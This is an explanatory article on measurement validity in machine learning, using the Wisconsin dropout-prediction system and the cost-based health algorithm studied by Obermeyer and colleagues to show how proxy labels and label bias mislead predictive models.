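# Measurement validity in applied machine learning: do target variables, data and benchmarks represent the goals they stand for?

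## What does it mean for a measurement to be valid?

Measurement validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what its users want it to capture. Psychologists and education researchers developed the idea over the past century, mostly to work out what a test score shows about the person who took the test. It also applies to machine learning, in which a computer program finds patterns in recorded examples and uses them to make predictions about new cases. The people who build these programs often want to know something that nobody has recorded or could record, so they use the closest substitute available, such as a medical bill in place of an illness. A program can predict the substitute very well and still be of little use.

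### From a goal to a test score

In 2012 Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction launched the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimates how likely each public middle-school student is to finish high school on time. School staff can look up the scores online, and the department advises them to attend first to students in the high-risk category. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluates nearly a decade of the system's predictions, and we can use it to trace how one goal was turned into a number.

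The goal was a higher graduation rate. Predictions alone could not raise it, so the department had to assume that schools lacked information and would help the right students once they knew who they were. The schools were to learn each student's risk of dropping out. This risk is a *construct*, something one wants to know about but cannot observe directly. Measuring it requires an *operationalization*, a concrete quantity chosen to stand for the construct. In Wisconsin, this was whether a student received a diploma within the expected four years of high school. That recorded outcome is the *target variable*, or *label*, which the model learns to predict from the records of earlier students.

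Choosing this label assumes that finishing on time is nearly the same as not dropping out. But a student who takes five years to finish counts as a failure, just like one who left at sixteen. The problem is worse in colleges, as Anglin (2025) explains in *Addressing Threats to Validity in Supervised Machine Learning*, because college students often leave for a while and intend to return. One team whose work Anglin discusses therefore predicted whether a student would earn any college-level credential within six years, instead of predicting drop-out.

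The Wisconsin model's dataset contains more than 40 facts about each student, such as family income, state exam scores and school size. *Of Needles and Haystacks*, an account of how the state built the model, stresses that it needs only the administrative data that schools must collect anyway. Using only this data keeps the model cheap, but it assumes that the records hold what matters about a student and that future students will resemble past ones.

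The test score comes last and measures how well predictions match outcomes. The system did well on this measure. Nearly 97% of the students in its low-risk group graduated on time, against 70% of those in its high-risk group and about 90% statewide. But a good test score serves the goal only if accurate sorting produces more graduates. Perdomo and colleagues compared students just on either side of the cut-off between risk categories. They estimated that being placed in the higher-risk category raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from -2% to 12%, so the true effect could be zero. They also argue that ordinary facts about schools and districts would have identified a group just as suitable for help. If they are right, the problem was the initial assumption that schools lacked a list of names.

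Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that computer scientists tend to treat a construct and its operationalization as the same thing, and that many of the harms people attribute to unfair algorithms arise from mismatches between the two. Their plainest example is socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic standing relative to others. A researcher might use income as a *proxy*, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters. This would misclassify an artist with a large inheritance but few sales as poor.

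### True values and errors

Even a quantity that anyone can observe, such as height, comes with error. The simplest model of measurement is

observed value = true value + error.

With a decent ruler, the errors fall on both sides of the true height and average out to zero. If a single reading is typically off by 1 cm, the average of 100 independent readings is typically off by 0.1 cm, and more readings can bring it as close to the true height as needed. This kind of error does no harm when only the average is needed.

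Jacobs and Wallach cite research by Toma and colleagues, who found that both men and women overstate their height on dating profiles, but that men do so more often and by more. If, to use invented numbers, men add 2 cm on average and women add 1 cm, then an estimate from a million profiles will put men's average height about 2 cm too high and make the gap between men and women about 1 cm too wide. Collecting another million profiles will make the estimates more precise but won't correct either error.

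Random and systematic errors also affect labels differently. A model trained on enough examples can still learn mostly the right pattern if clerks mistype outcomes at random. But when the recorded labels differ systematically from the true outcomes, which is called *label bias*, the model learns the bias too. The data developers hold out for testing usually contain the same bias, so the test doesn't reveal it. This is roughly how a health algorithm that used the cost of care as its label for need came to underestimate Black patients' need for care.

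### Reliability

Random error that may be harmless in an average can still harm a person who receives a single score. Many American school districts rate teachers with value-added models, which use changes in students' test scores as a proxy for teacher effectiveness. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of Tim Clifford, a respected New York City middle-school teacher with over 26 years of experience, who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching hardly changes that much in a year, so something else must have affected the score. This is only one case, but critics have found large year-to-year swings in many such models, and districts have used the scores to decide who keeps a job.

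What Clifford's scores lacked is *reliability*, the degree to which repeated measurement of the same thing gives the same result. Checking for it can be cheap. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system measured a claimant's monthly income over a one-month window that opened when the person applied. Someone paid £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. Had the developers run the same claimant through windows with different starting dates, they would have seen the answer jump. (A changed result can also be honest news: adults do get shorter as they age.)

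A reliable measurement can still be invalid. A ruler with its first two centimeters sawn off is wrong by the same amount every time. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, placed reliability and validity on one scale, based on how similar the methods being compared are. Agreement between two very similar methods of measuring the same thing is evidence of reliability, while agreement between two very different methods is evidence of validity.

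### Validity

According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, psychologists in the first half of the twentieth century treated validity as a statistic that showed how well test scores correlated with some other measure, called the criterion. This works when the criterion is what one cares about. For example, an employer who hires with a block-arranging test only needs the test to predict good work.

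Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, addressed the harder case, in which no available criterion is good enough to serve as the standard. Suppose that students who score higher on a test also have sweatier palms when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition. To decide, a researcher has to work out what else should be true under each explanation. In the paper's example, the scores also rise with friends' ratings of tenseness (a correlation of 0.45, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) and with scores on an established anxiety scale (0.68). They barely vary with social class or career aims, as they should if the test measured ambition. This evidence favors the anxiety explanation for now. Researchers establish *construct validity*, the degree to which a measure captures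 its construct, by accumulating evidence of this kind, since no single comparison is decisive.

Cronbach and Meehl also pointed out that a new measure may turn out to be better than the standard first used to check it. People first trusted the thermometer because it agreed with their sense of hot and cold, but now they trust the thermometer when the two disagree.

Campbell and Fiske added that measures can correlate because they share a method. In 1934 data on schoolchildren, classmates rated one another's courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The classmates' ratings for courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings for honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy on the word test. The ratings evidently reflected mostly the rating method. A measure therefore needs to correlate with other measures of the same construct (*convergent validity*) and not correlate too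 strongly with measures of different constructs (*discriminant validity*).

By the 1990s the field had many kinds of validity, and Samuel Messick combined them back into one in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He treated validity as a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself, so the same test can support one conclusion and fail to support another. An interpretation can go wrong because the test leaves out part of the construct or because the score also reflects something outside it. For example, weak readers who know the science lose marks on a science exam written in difficult prose. Outside factors can also raise scores. A reading test is too easy for a pupil who already knows the passage, much as a test of a language model is too easy if its questions were in the training data.

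Jacobs and Wallach draw on these traditions for a list of seven aspects, with examples that need no statistics.

| Aspect | What to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Measured by income, a chief executive ranks above a barista in socioeconomic status. |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Income leaves out wealth, education and occupation. |
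| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other sound measures of the same construct? | A teacher with excellent reviews from colleagues and parents gets a low value-added score. |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up some other construct? | A status measure that matched gender perfectly would be suspect. |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things that are not built into it? | Measured height should partly predict weight. |
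| Hypothesis validity | Does it bear out what researchers already believe about the construct? | People with low measured status should tend to have worse health. |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Counters set by standing height shut out a cook in a wheelchair. |

Predictive validity is the easiest of these to misread, because it can be confused with machine-learning developers' routine test of whether a model predicts its target for people it has not seen before. Even if a model forecasts next year's medical bills very accurately, its predictive validity depends on whether its scores also track measures that were not put into it, such as blood pressure or kidney function. Evidence of convergent validity can also mislead. Two crime-risk scores that both rely on arrests will probably agree, but their agreement is not evidence about crimes that led to no arrest.

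Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, rather than pass or fail, that people must argue for. That argument is often missing. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) makes this criticism of *benchmarks*, the fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare AI models.

### Do consequences belong to validity?

The last row of the table is disputed. Messick counted the social consequences of testing as evidence about validity, though he rejected "consequential validity" as a separate type. He did not count every adverse consequence against the test. A group's low scores are evidence against the test if they occur because it demands something irrelevant, but they are a problem for social policy if a sound test shows that the group has learned less.

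In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2015), Gregory Cizek argues that the definition of validity should exclude the consequences of testing. Cizek treats what a score means and whether anyone should use it as separate questions that need separate evidence. On this view, proof that a biology exam matches the curriculum does not establish that schools should withhold diplomas from students who fail it. If the exam drives students out of school, that has no bearing on whether it measures biology. Cizek adds that nobody has ever produced the single combined judgment that Messick's definition calls for. In *The concept of validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden give an even narrower definition, under which a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores.

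Cizek grants that consequences occasionally expose a bad measure. In one experiment on packing golf balls, men did poorly because the assembly line stood too close for people with long arms, so the results partly measured arm length. Messick would have agreed. Much of the dispute is over what to call "validity", and Newton and Baird (2016), in *The great validity debate*, found it unresolved after about two decades, even though none of the participants denied that somebody must evaluate a test's use as well as its meaning. Cizek's separation of the two is useful for predictive models. Wisconsin's scores, for example, sorted students accurately, but whether schools should have spent money on them is a separate question.

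### Constructs on which people disagree

Some constructs are hard to measure because people disagree about what they are. Jacobs and Wallach's main example is fairness. American courts have used a score called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Julia Angwin and colleagues found that it wrongly labeled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Northpointe, the company that developed it, replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true. Several researchers then proved that when the groups' reoffending rates differ, a score like this cannot have equal error rates for both groups and also mean the same probability of reoffending for each. More data will not settle which property to prefer, because the two sides want different things from a fair score.

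Less charged constructs have the same difficulty. A software engineer who tests a model's mathematical ability wants to know whether it will calculate correctly in a particular product, while a cognitive scientist may want to know how it resembles human thinking. No single test will satisfy both. Jacobs and Wallach advise stating openly which understanding of the construct a measure serves. AI does not remove that step. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) observes that AI makes candidate measures easy to produce, but that choosing among them still takes theory and knowledge of the setting.

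### How people score a predictive model

A few standard metrics describe how well a model predicts its target. Suppose 100 of 1,000 students fail to graduate on time, and a model flags 150 of the 1,000 as high-risk.

| | Did not graduate on time | Graduated on time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 60 of 150, or 40%. Accuracy, the share of all students whom the model classed correctly, is 87%, but a model that flagged nobody would score 90%. Anglin warns that when the outcome is rare, a model can have high accuracy and still fail to find the true cases.

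Most models give each person a score and leave the cut-off to the user. *Calibration* is agreement between predicted and actual outcomes among people with the same score. Of the students given a 40% risk, about 40% should fail to graduate on time. *AUC* ("area under the curve") measures only how well the scores rank people, so halving every score would ruin the calibration without changing the AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen student who did not graduate on time has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen student who did, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the model above gave one score to everyone it flagged and a lower one to everyone else, its AUC would be 0.75.

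All of these figures are calculated as if the label were the truth. Anglin points out that "true positive" and "true negative" mean only that the prediction agreed with the recorded outcome. Suppose 20 of the 60 students the model correctly flagged finish in a fifth year, and nobody else does. If the school cares about students who leave for good, there are 80 of them, and the model flagged 40. Its sensitivity for that outcome is 50% and its positive predictive value is 27%, but the table would be the same because it uses four-year graduation records.

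## What went wrong when a health algorithm predicted cost instead of illness?

Many American hospitals run "high-risk care management" programs for patients with complex health problems. The programs offer dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. These services are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use commercial software to decide who should get a place. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

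Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used of these tools. They had the model's inputs, scores and label, as well as the patients' later medical records, whereas outside researchers usually have to guess how a commercial algorithm works. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, and they traced the difference to the label.

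### How the hospital used the scores

The model's inputs come from a year of insurance claims and include age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. It predicts what a patient's medical care will cost the following year, although its stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs.

The researchers worked with a large academic hospital that automatically identified patients for enrollment in its program if their risk was above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital gave their primary care doctors background information and asked them to consider whether the program would help.

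The main sample consisted of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all enrolled between 2013 and 2015. Their average age was about 51, and 63% were women. All were insured, so a lack of coverage cannot explain the findings.

### Equal costs, unequal health

The researchers first checked whether the model's scores were calibrated for cost, the label it was trained to predict. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A given score meant roughly the same future cost for Black and white patients, so an auditor who looked only at costs would have found almost no bias.

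Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Diagnosis counts can mislead because people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, but physical measurements also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score. Using results from earlier medical research, the team calculated that the gap in blood pressure implied a 7.6% difference in mortality, and the gap in blood sugar a 30% difference.

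Two groups can have the same costs but very different health if one group generates lower costs at the same level of illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs per year. The gap was still $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

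Suppose, using invented numbers, that care for a white patient with three chronic conditions costs $10,000 a year, and care for a Black patient with the same three costs $8,200. A Black patient whose care costs $10,000 will then usually be sicker, with perhaps four conditions. A model that predicts costs perfectly will give this patient the same score as the white patient with three conditions. Leaving race out of the inputs doesn't prevent this, because the label already reflects the lower spending on Black patients.

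Average costs would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients in the sample cost about 12% more than white patients ($8,442 a year against $7,540), but they had 58% more active chronic conditions.

The study does not settle why hospitals and insurers spent less on equally ill Black patients, but it cites earlier work on several possible causes. Even insured patients may lack transportation or be unable to leave a job or a child for an appointment. Many Black patients distrust the health system, and doctors' perceptions of them may affect treatment. In one trial in Oakland, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white one. Whatever the causes, any group that gets less care than it needs will look healthier than it is in a record of costs. In written testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform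 medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) extends the argument to poorer, rural and less-educated patients.

### The label experiment

Predicting cost was a defensible choice. The program was partly meant to save money, insurance claims record costs well, and the rest of the industry also predicted cost. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools, including this one, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost.

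To find out how much the choice of label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. All three used the same method, again without race, and differed only in what they predicted: total cost, "avoidable" cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), or how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year.

The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores. The three middle columns give this group's share of the total for all patients in the test data.

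| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but none was more than 4.4 percentage points behind the best in any column. The researchers call the three models' performance notably similar. That description is fair for a developer choosing among them on overall accuracy, although the group chosen by predicted cost accounted for almost 30% fewer chronic conditions than the group chosen by predicted illness. The racial make-up of the groups differed far more, with the share of Black patients nearly doubling from the top row to the bottom.

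The target in the middle row, avoidable cost, is still a cost. But predicting it probably disadvantages Black patients less because emergency care is one of the few kinds of care on which their costs were higher.

### Where the 46.5% comes from

The study's best-known figure is the estimate in its abstract that remedying the disparity would raise the share of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers got this estimate from a simulation that involved no retraining, though it is easy to mistake it for the result of retraining the model on a better label.

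The researchers started with the patients whom the original model placed above the 97th percentile, of whom 17.7% were Black. They then compared a white patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it, and swapped the two if the white patient had fewer chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally healthy. By then, 46.5% of the patients above it were Black.

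No hospital could choose patients this way, because the swaps depend on how healthy patients turned out to be, which nobody knows in advance. The procedure also only replaces white patients with Black patients, so a very sick white patient below the cut-off stays there. It measures how unequal health was at the cut-off and does not predict whom a better model would select.

The retraining figures in the table are 14.1% and 26.7%. The first is lower than the original algorithm's 17.7% because it comes from the team's own cost model, which they fitted to this hospital's patients, while the manufacturer trained the original on national data.

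### What the doctors corrected

Doctors could have corrected for flaws in the scores, since the hospital asked for their judgment on everyone who scored above the 55th percentile. About 1.3% of patients in the sample enrolled in the program, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues compared that share with the shares that would result from several other ways of filling the same number of places.

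| How patients got a place | Black patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrollment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. This may overstate the correction, because 19.2% was not statistically distinguishable from the 18.3% expected by chance (P = 0.83). The enrolled patients also had no more chronic conditions than a random draw would have produced. But enrollment depended partly on administrative rules, such as which practice a patient attended, so the table does not isolate the doctors' judgment. Some doctors may also have deliberately chosen patients they thought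 they could help over the sickest ones.

### The manufacturer's replication

After finishing their work, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on national data covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same problem. Black patients in this dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The original result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one hospital.

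The two sides then jointly tested a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. They kept the same sample, inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Some improvement was to be expected, since the new label included health, which the researchers also used to measure the bias. Still, the experiment showed that the company could remove most of this disparity without new patient data or a new kind of model.

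The study did not name the product, but Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group. That October, New York's financial and health regulators called on UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. The company replied that the researchers had confirmed that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do."

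UnitedHealth also argued that the score was only one of many pieces of information, and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most. An industry analyst, Cynthia Burghard, raised a similar point in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, asking whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it. The question is reasonable, because a cost model is valid for forecasting a budget. But the enrollment figures give little reason to think that doctors would correct the ranking. Developers also bear some of the responsibility if they sell a cost forecast as a measure of need. Obermeyer told the Senate in 2024 that many still did, and that many of the biased algorithms were still in use.

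Obermeyer asked public health programs to pay only for tools whose developers state plainly what they predict, and to have the predictions tested on independent data, both overall and for protected groups. Buyers could do this without access to a company's code. (Obermeyer co-founded a company that offers such testing free of charge.)

### Regulation up to 2026

In May 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under Section 1557, the nondiscrimination provision of the Affordable Care Act. The rule has a section on "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024). Health care providers may not use such tools to discriminate by race, sex, age or disability, among other grounds (McDermott Will & Emery, *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*). The broad definition includes tools that assess a patient's health or eligibility for care,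 and even flowcharts (Crowell & Moring, *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*). A court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in 2025, but the rest remains in force (Federal Register, 2026).

Other federal protections are shrinking. Since January 2025, the makers of certified health-record software have had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply, including its intended use, the data behind it and how it was validated. A buyer could have used these facts to notice that a tool for finding sick patients actually predicted their medical costs. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a rule finalized in October will end this requirement on December 28, 2026. The responsible office argued that clinicians rarely opened the information and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. Critics replied that its real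 readers were the hospital staff who buy tools and check their safety. Hospitals that want the same facts can still demand them in their contracts.

Nonalgorithmic adds that the nondiscrimination rule is now the only federal safeguard for many of these tools. How well it covers a case like Impact Pro is uncertain. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) discusses another new rule from the department, which eliminates "disparate impact" under Title VI, the civil rights law that bans racial discrimination in federally funded programs. Disparate impact is the principle that a practice can be discriminatory because it harms one group more, even if it formally treats everyone alike. A model that never receives a patient's race and still ranks Black patients too low is a clear example.

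### Need and benefit

Even a hospital that could measure need perfectly would have to assume that the patients with the greatest need would gain the most from the program. Obermeyer and colleagues state this assumption. In *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, lecture slides for an MIT economics course, Autor (2025) calls it the key assumption because it turns the choice of patients into a pure prediction problem.

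The benefit to a patient is a causal effect. If the outcome is days spent in the hospital, then

benefit = days without the program − days with the program.

A patient with advanced heart failure might spend 20 days in the hospital without the program and 19 with it, while a patient with poorly controlled diabetes might spend 8 days without it and 3 with it. The first patient has the greater need, but the program spares the second five days in the hospital and the first only one. No record contains both numbers for the same person, since each patient either enrolls or doesn't. Accurate predictions of cost or illness can therefore be a poor guide to how much each patient would benefit.

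Predicting avoidable cost doesn't get around this problem, even though the programs work mainly by preventing medical crises that lead to very expensive care. The researchers counted a cost as avoidable if it came from an emergency visit or a hospital stay, whether or not a nurse's phone call could have prevented it.

A large effect of the program on patients' health in the same year would have distorted the comparison of scores with health, so the researchers ran several checks for such an effect and found no sign of one. We therefore cannot assume that a place in the program made these patients much healthier, although it may have prevented emergencies without changing their average blood pressure, or taken longer to work. Similarly, the scores used in Wisconsin's schools sorted students well but had no clear effect on graduation.

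It is also unclear how choosing patients by benefit would affect the racial gap. Black patients might gain more than equally ill white patients if the program gave them care they had been missing, or less if the obstacle was something a nurse could not fix, such as an employer who gives no time off. A hospital could find out by offering places at random to patients with a wide range of scores and comparing the gains across scores and groups. It might also decide that the sickest patients should come first even if the program helps them less, in which case need would be the right thing to measure.

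## When does a better prediction of the proxy mean a worse prediction of the goal?

Suppose each unit of medical need leads to $1,000 a year of spending in group A but only $800 in group B, because people in group B get less care for the same illness. A model that predicts costs perfectly will give the same score, $8,000, to a person in group A with 8 units of need and a person in group B with 10. It will rank someone in group A with 9 units, who costs $9,000, above the person in group B with 10. Predicting cost more accurately can't correct this ranking, because the cost predictions are already perfect.

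A model that predicts cost less accurately could rank patients by need more accurately. Suppose a model receives each patient's symptoms, which reveal need exactly, but not the patient's group. If the groups are equally large at every level of need, its best prediction is $900 per unit of need. It predicts $9,000 for everyone with 10 units, although their care costs $10,000 or $8,000, depending on the group. Its cost predictions are always wrong, but it ranks everyone correctly by need. Adding the group as an input would remove the errors in cost but make the ranking less accurate.

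Leaving out group membership helps here only because the symptoms measure need directly. If the main input were last year's medical bill, it would already reflect the lower spending on group B. This is one reason the health algorithm in the previous section could underestimate Black patients' needs without using race.

### Random and systematic label errors

The simplest kind of label error is random noise unrelated to the inputs. The best prediction of the noisy label then equals the best prediction of the true outcome plus a constant, so both predictions rank people in the same order. More examples help average out the noise. Extra inputs are also safe in this case, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*.

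Yes-or-no labels are slightly more complicated. If the records miss a share β of true cases and wrongly add a share α of the others, then

recorded risk = (1 − β) × true risk + α × (1 − true risk).

If the records miss 20% of true cases and wrongly add 20% of non-cases, a true risk of 50% gives a recorded risk of 50%, so everyone stays on the same side of a 50% cut-off. If the records instead miss 40% of true cases and add none, a person needs a true risk of 83% to reach a recorded risk of 50%. The model will then miss many likely cases at that cut-off, but it still ranks people correctly, and a user who knew the error rate could lower the cut-off.

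No single cut-off works when error rates differ between groups. Suppose the records miss 10% of true cases in group A and 40% in group B. A person in group B with a true risk of 60% then has a recorded risk of 36%, lower than the 40.5% recorded for a person in group A with a true risk of 45%. More data will only make the estimates of these misleading numbers more precise.

In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) used simulated data, where they knew the true outcomes, to test the effect of label errors that are more common in one direction than the other. With 60,000 examples, a model trained on the true outcomes was right 77% of the time, and one trained on labels with 20% errors in both directions was right 75% of the time. Accuracy fell to 51% when the labels marked 40% of positive cases as negative, and to 62% when they marked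 40% of negative cases as positive. Averaged over the settings with uneven errors, the models trained on faulty labels stopped improving by about 50,000 examples.

Collecting more data is a common remedy for biased algorithms. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky argue in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* that this remedy typically does not account for bias in the labels.

Overall accuracy may also fail to reveal biased labels. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes experiments that changed positive labels to negative ones in a disadvantaged group and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positive and on negative cases. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, changing 20% of one racial group's positive labels had no clear effect on a standard model (0.67 before, 0.68 after), while changing all of them lowered its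 balanced accuracy to 0.55. In a dataset on income, changing every positive label for the disadvantaged gender lowered it only from 0.77 to 0.73.

### A theorem about leaving inputs out

Many developers give a model every input they have, expecting it to ignore the useless ones. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues call this the "kitchen sink" approach and show how it can fail when the label is a proxy. Their theorem compares two models trained on the proxy, one with an extra input and one without. It measures each model's average squared error in predicting the true outcome:

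error with the extra input − error without it = M − 2C.

*M* is the variance of the new predictions among people who are alike on all the other inputs. It measures how much the extra input moves the predictions, and it equals the improvement in predicting the proxy. *C* is the covariance between the new predictions and the true outcome among the same people, so it is positive if those with higher true outcomes tend to get higher predictions.

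If the proxy is the true outcome, C equals M and the error in predicting the true outcome falls by M. If the extra input is unrelated to the true outcome among otherwise similar people, C is zero and that error rises by M, the same amount by which the error on the proxy falls. If C is negative, the error on the true outcome rises by more than M.

A corollary gives a simpler test for a single input that enters the model linearly. Dropping the input improves the prediction of the true outcome if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it correlates positively with the proxy and negatively with the true outcome, or the reverse.

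This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because an input can do harm even if both correlations are positive. By the equation, dropping such an input helps whenever the model gives it more than twice the weight that would best predict the true outcome.

### Neighborhoods and arrests

American judges often use risk scores when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The goal is to predict crimes, but the available label is arrests, so a defendant's neighborhood could distort the predictions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two people have two past arrests each, but police make an arrest for every second offense in the first person's neighborhood and for every tenth in the second person's.

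1. The first person has probably committed 4 offenses and the second 20, because the same arrest record takes fewer offenses where policing is heavier.
2. Past behavior is only a partial guide to future behavior. If the average in both neighborhoods is 10 offenses, and people tend to move halfway back toward the average, we should expect 7 offenses from the first person and 15 from the second.
3. At the same arrest rates, that means an average of 3.5 future arrests for the first person and 1.5 for the second.

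A model that is given each person's neighborhood will correctly predict more arrests for the first person. A judge who reads the score as a forecast of crime will rank the two people in the wrong order. Without the neighborhood, the model gives them equal scores, which predict arrests less accurately but crime more accurately.

The reversal appears because the comparison is between people with the same number of past arrests. Offending and heavy policing both lead to arrests, so among these people, those under heavier policing have usually offended less. Statisticians call a variable with two causes, like the arrest record here, a collider.

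Zanger-Tishler and colleagues built a mathematical version in which every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They set the effect of policing on arrests, the effect of behavior on arrests and the persistence of behavior all to 0.4. If the neighborhood has no effect on behavior, the formulas in their appendix show that, among people with equal past arrests, policing has a covariance of +0.31 with future arrests and −0.064 with future offending. Because the signs are opposite, the model should leave the neighborhood out.

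The answer changes if living in a heavily policed neighborhood is associated with more offending. By the same formulas, the second covariance becomes positive once that effect exceeds about 0.09. The simpler model, which leaves out neighborhood, still predicts offending better until the effect reaches about 0.38, almost as large as the effect of policing on arrests.

### Two case studies

In the first case study, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict rearrest, using records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The simple model used age and the number of past arrests, and the complex one also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district.

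The rearrests were real, but the researchers simulated future offending because nobody had recorded it. They gave each person a probability of offending based on age, past arrests and district, and varied the district's effect from strongly negative to strongly positive. For example, under their formula, a 30-year-old with two past arrests who is not in a heavily policed district has a 43% chance of offending. For the same person in a heavily policed district, the chance is 21% if the district's effect is set to −1 and 67% if it is +1.

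The simple model had the higher AUC for offending when the district's effect was negative, and the complex model had the higher AUC when the effect was sufficiently positive. All the AUCs were roughly between 0.68 and 0.74. These results follow from the assumed effects, so they aren't evidence about which assumption is true of the county. Assuming a negative effect builds in the kind of reversal that the corollary describes.

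The second case study returns to the patients that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. To protect privacy, the team released a synthetic dataset that imitates the statistical patterns in the real records. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models on it to predict the next year's medical costs. The complex model had 150 inputs covering current health, past costs and demographics, including race. The simple model had only the 128 inputs on current health.

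They then counted how many of the highest-scoring patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The simple model found more of these patients at every program size they tried, up to about 20,000 places, and it also selected more Black patients. Removing past costs and demographics had made its spending forecast closer to a forecast of illness.

This is stronger evidence than the arrest study, because the researchers did not choose the relationship between the inputs and health. But they removed 22 inputs at once, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from dropping past costs and how much from dropping race, which the original commercial algorithm already left out. Predicting health directly would also be a better remedy than dropping inputs, since the dataset contains health outcomes.

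### Labels that past decisions have changed

So far, the only problem has been that the label measures the wrong thing. Past decisions can also change the outcome or determine whether anyone records it. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses causal diagrams to distinguish five problems, which the following examples illustrate.

| Problem | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
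| Outcome measurement error | The label differs systematically from the outcome that matters. | Medical costs stand in for medical need. |
| Intervention effects | A past decision changed the outcome. | A care program prevents a heart attack. |
| Selective labels | The outcome is on record only after one of the possible decisions. | Courts can observe reoffending before trial only among people they release. |
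| Selection bias | Decision-makers chose some kinds of people more often than others. | A bank has mostly lent to people with high incomes. |
| Confounding | Something missing from the data affected both the decision and the outcome. | A doctor enrolls patients who look frail. |

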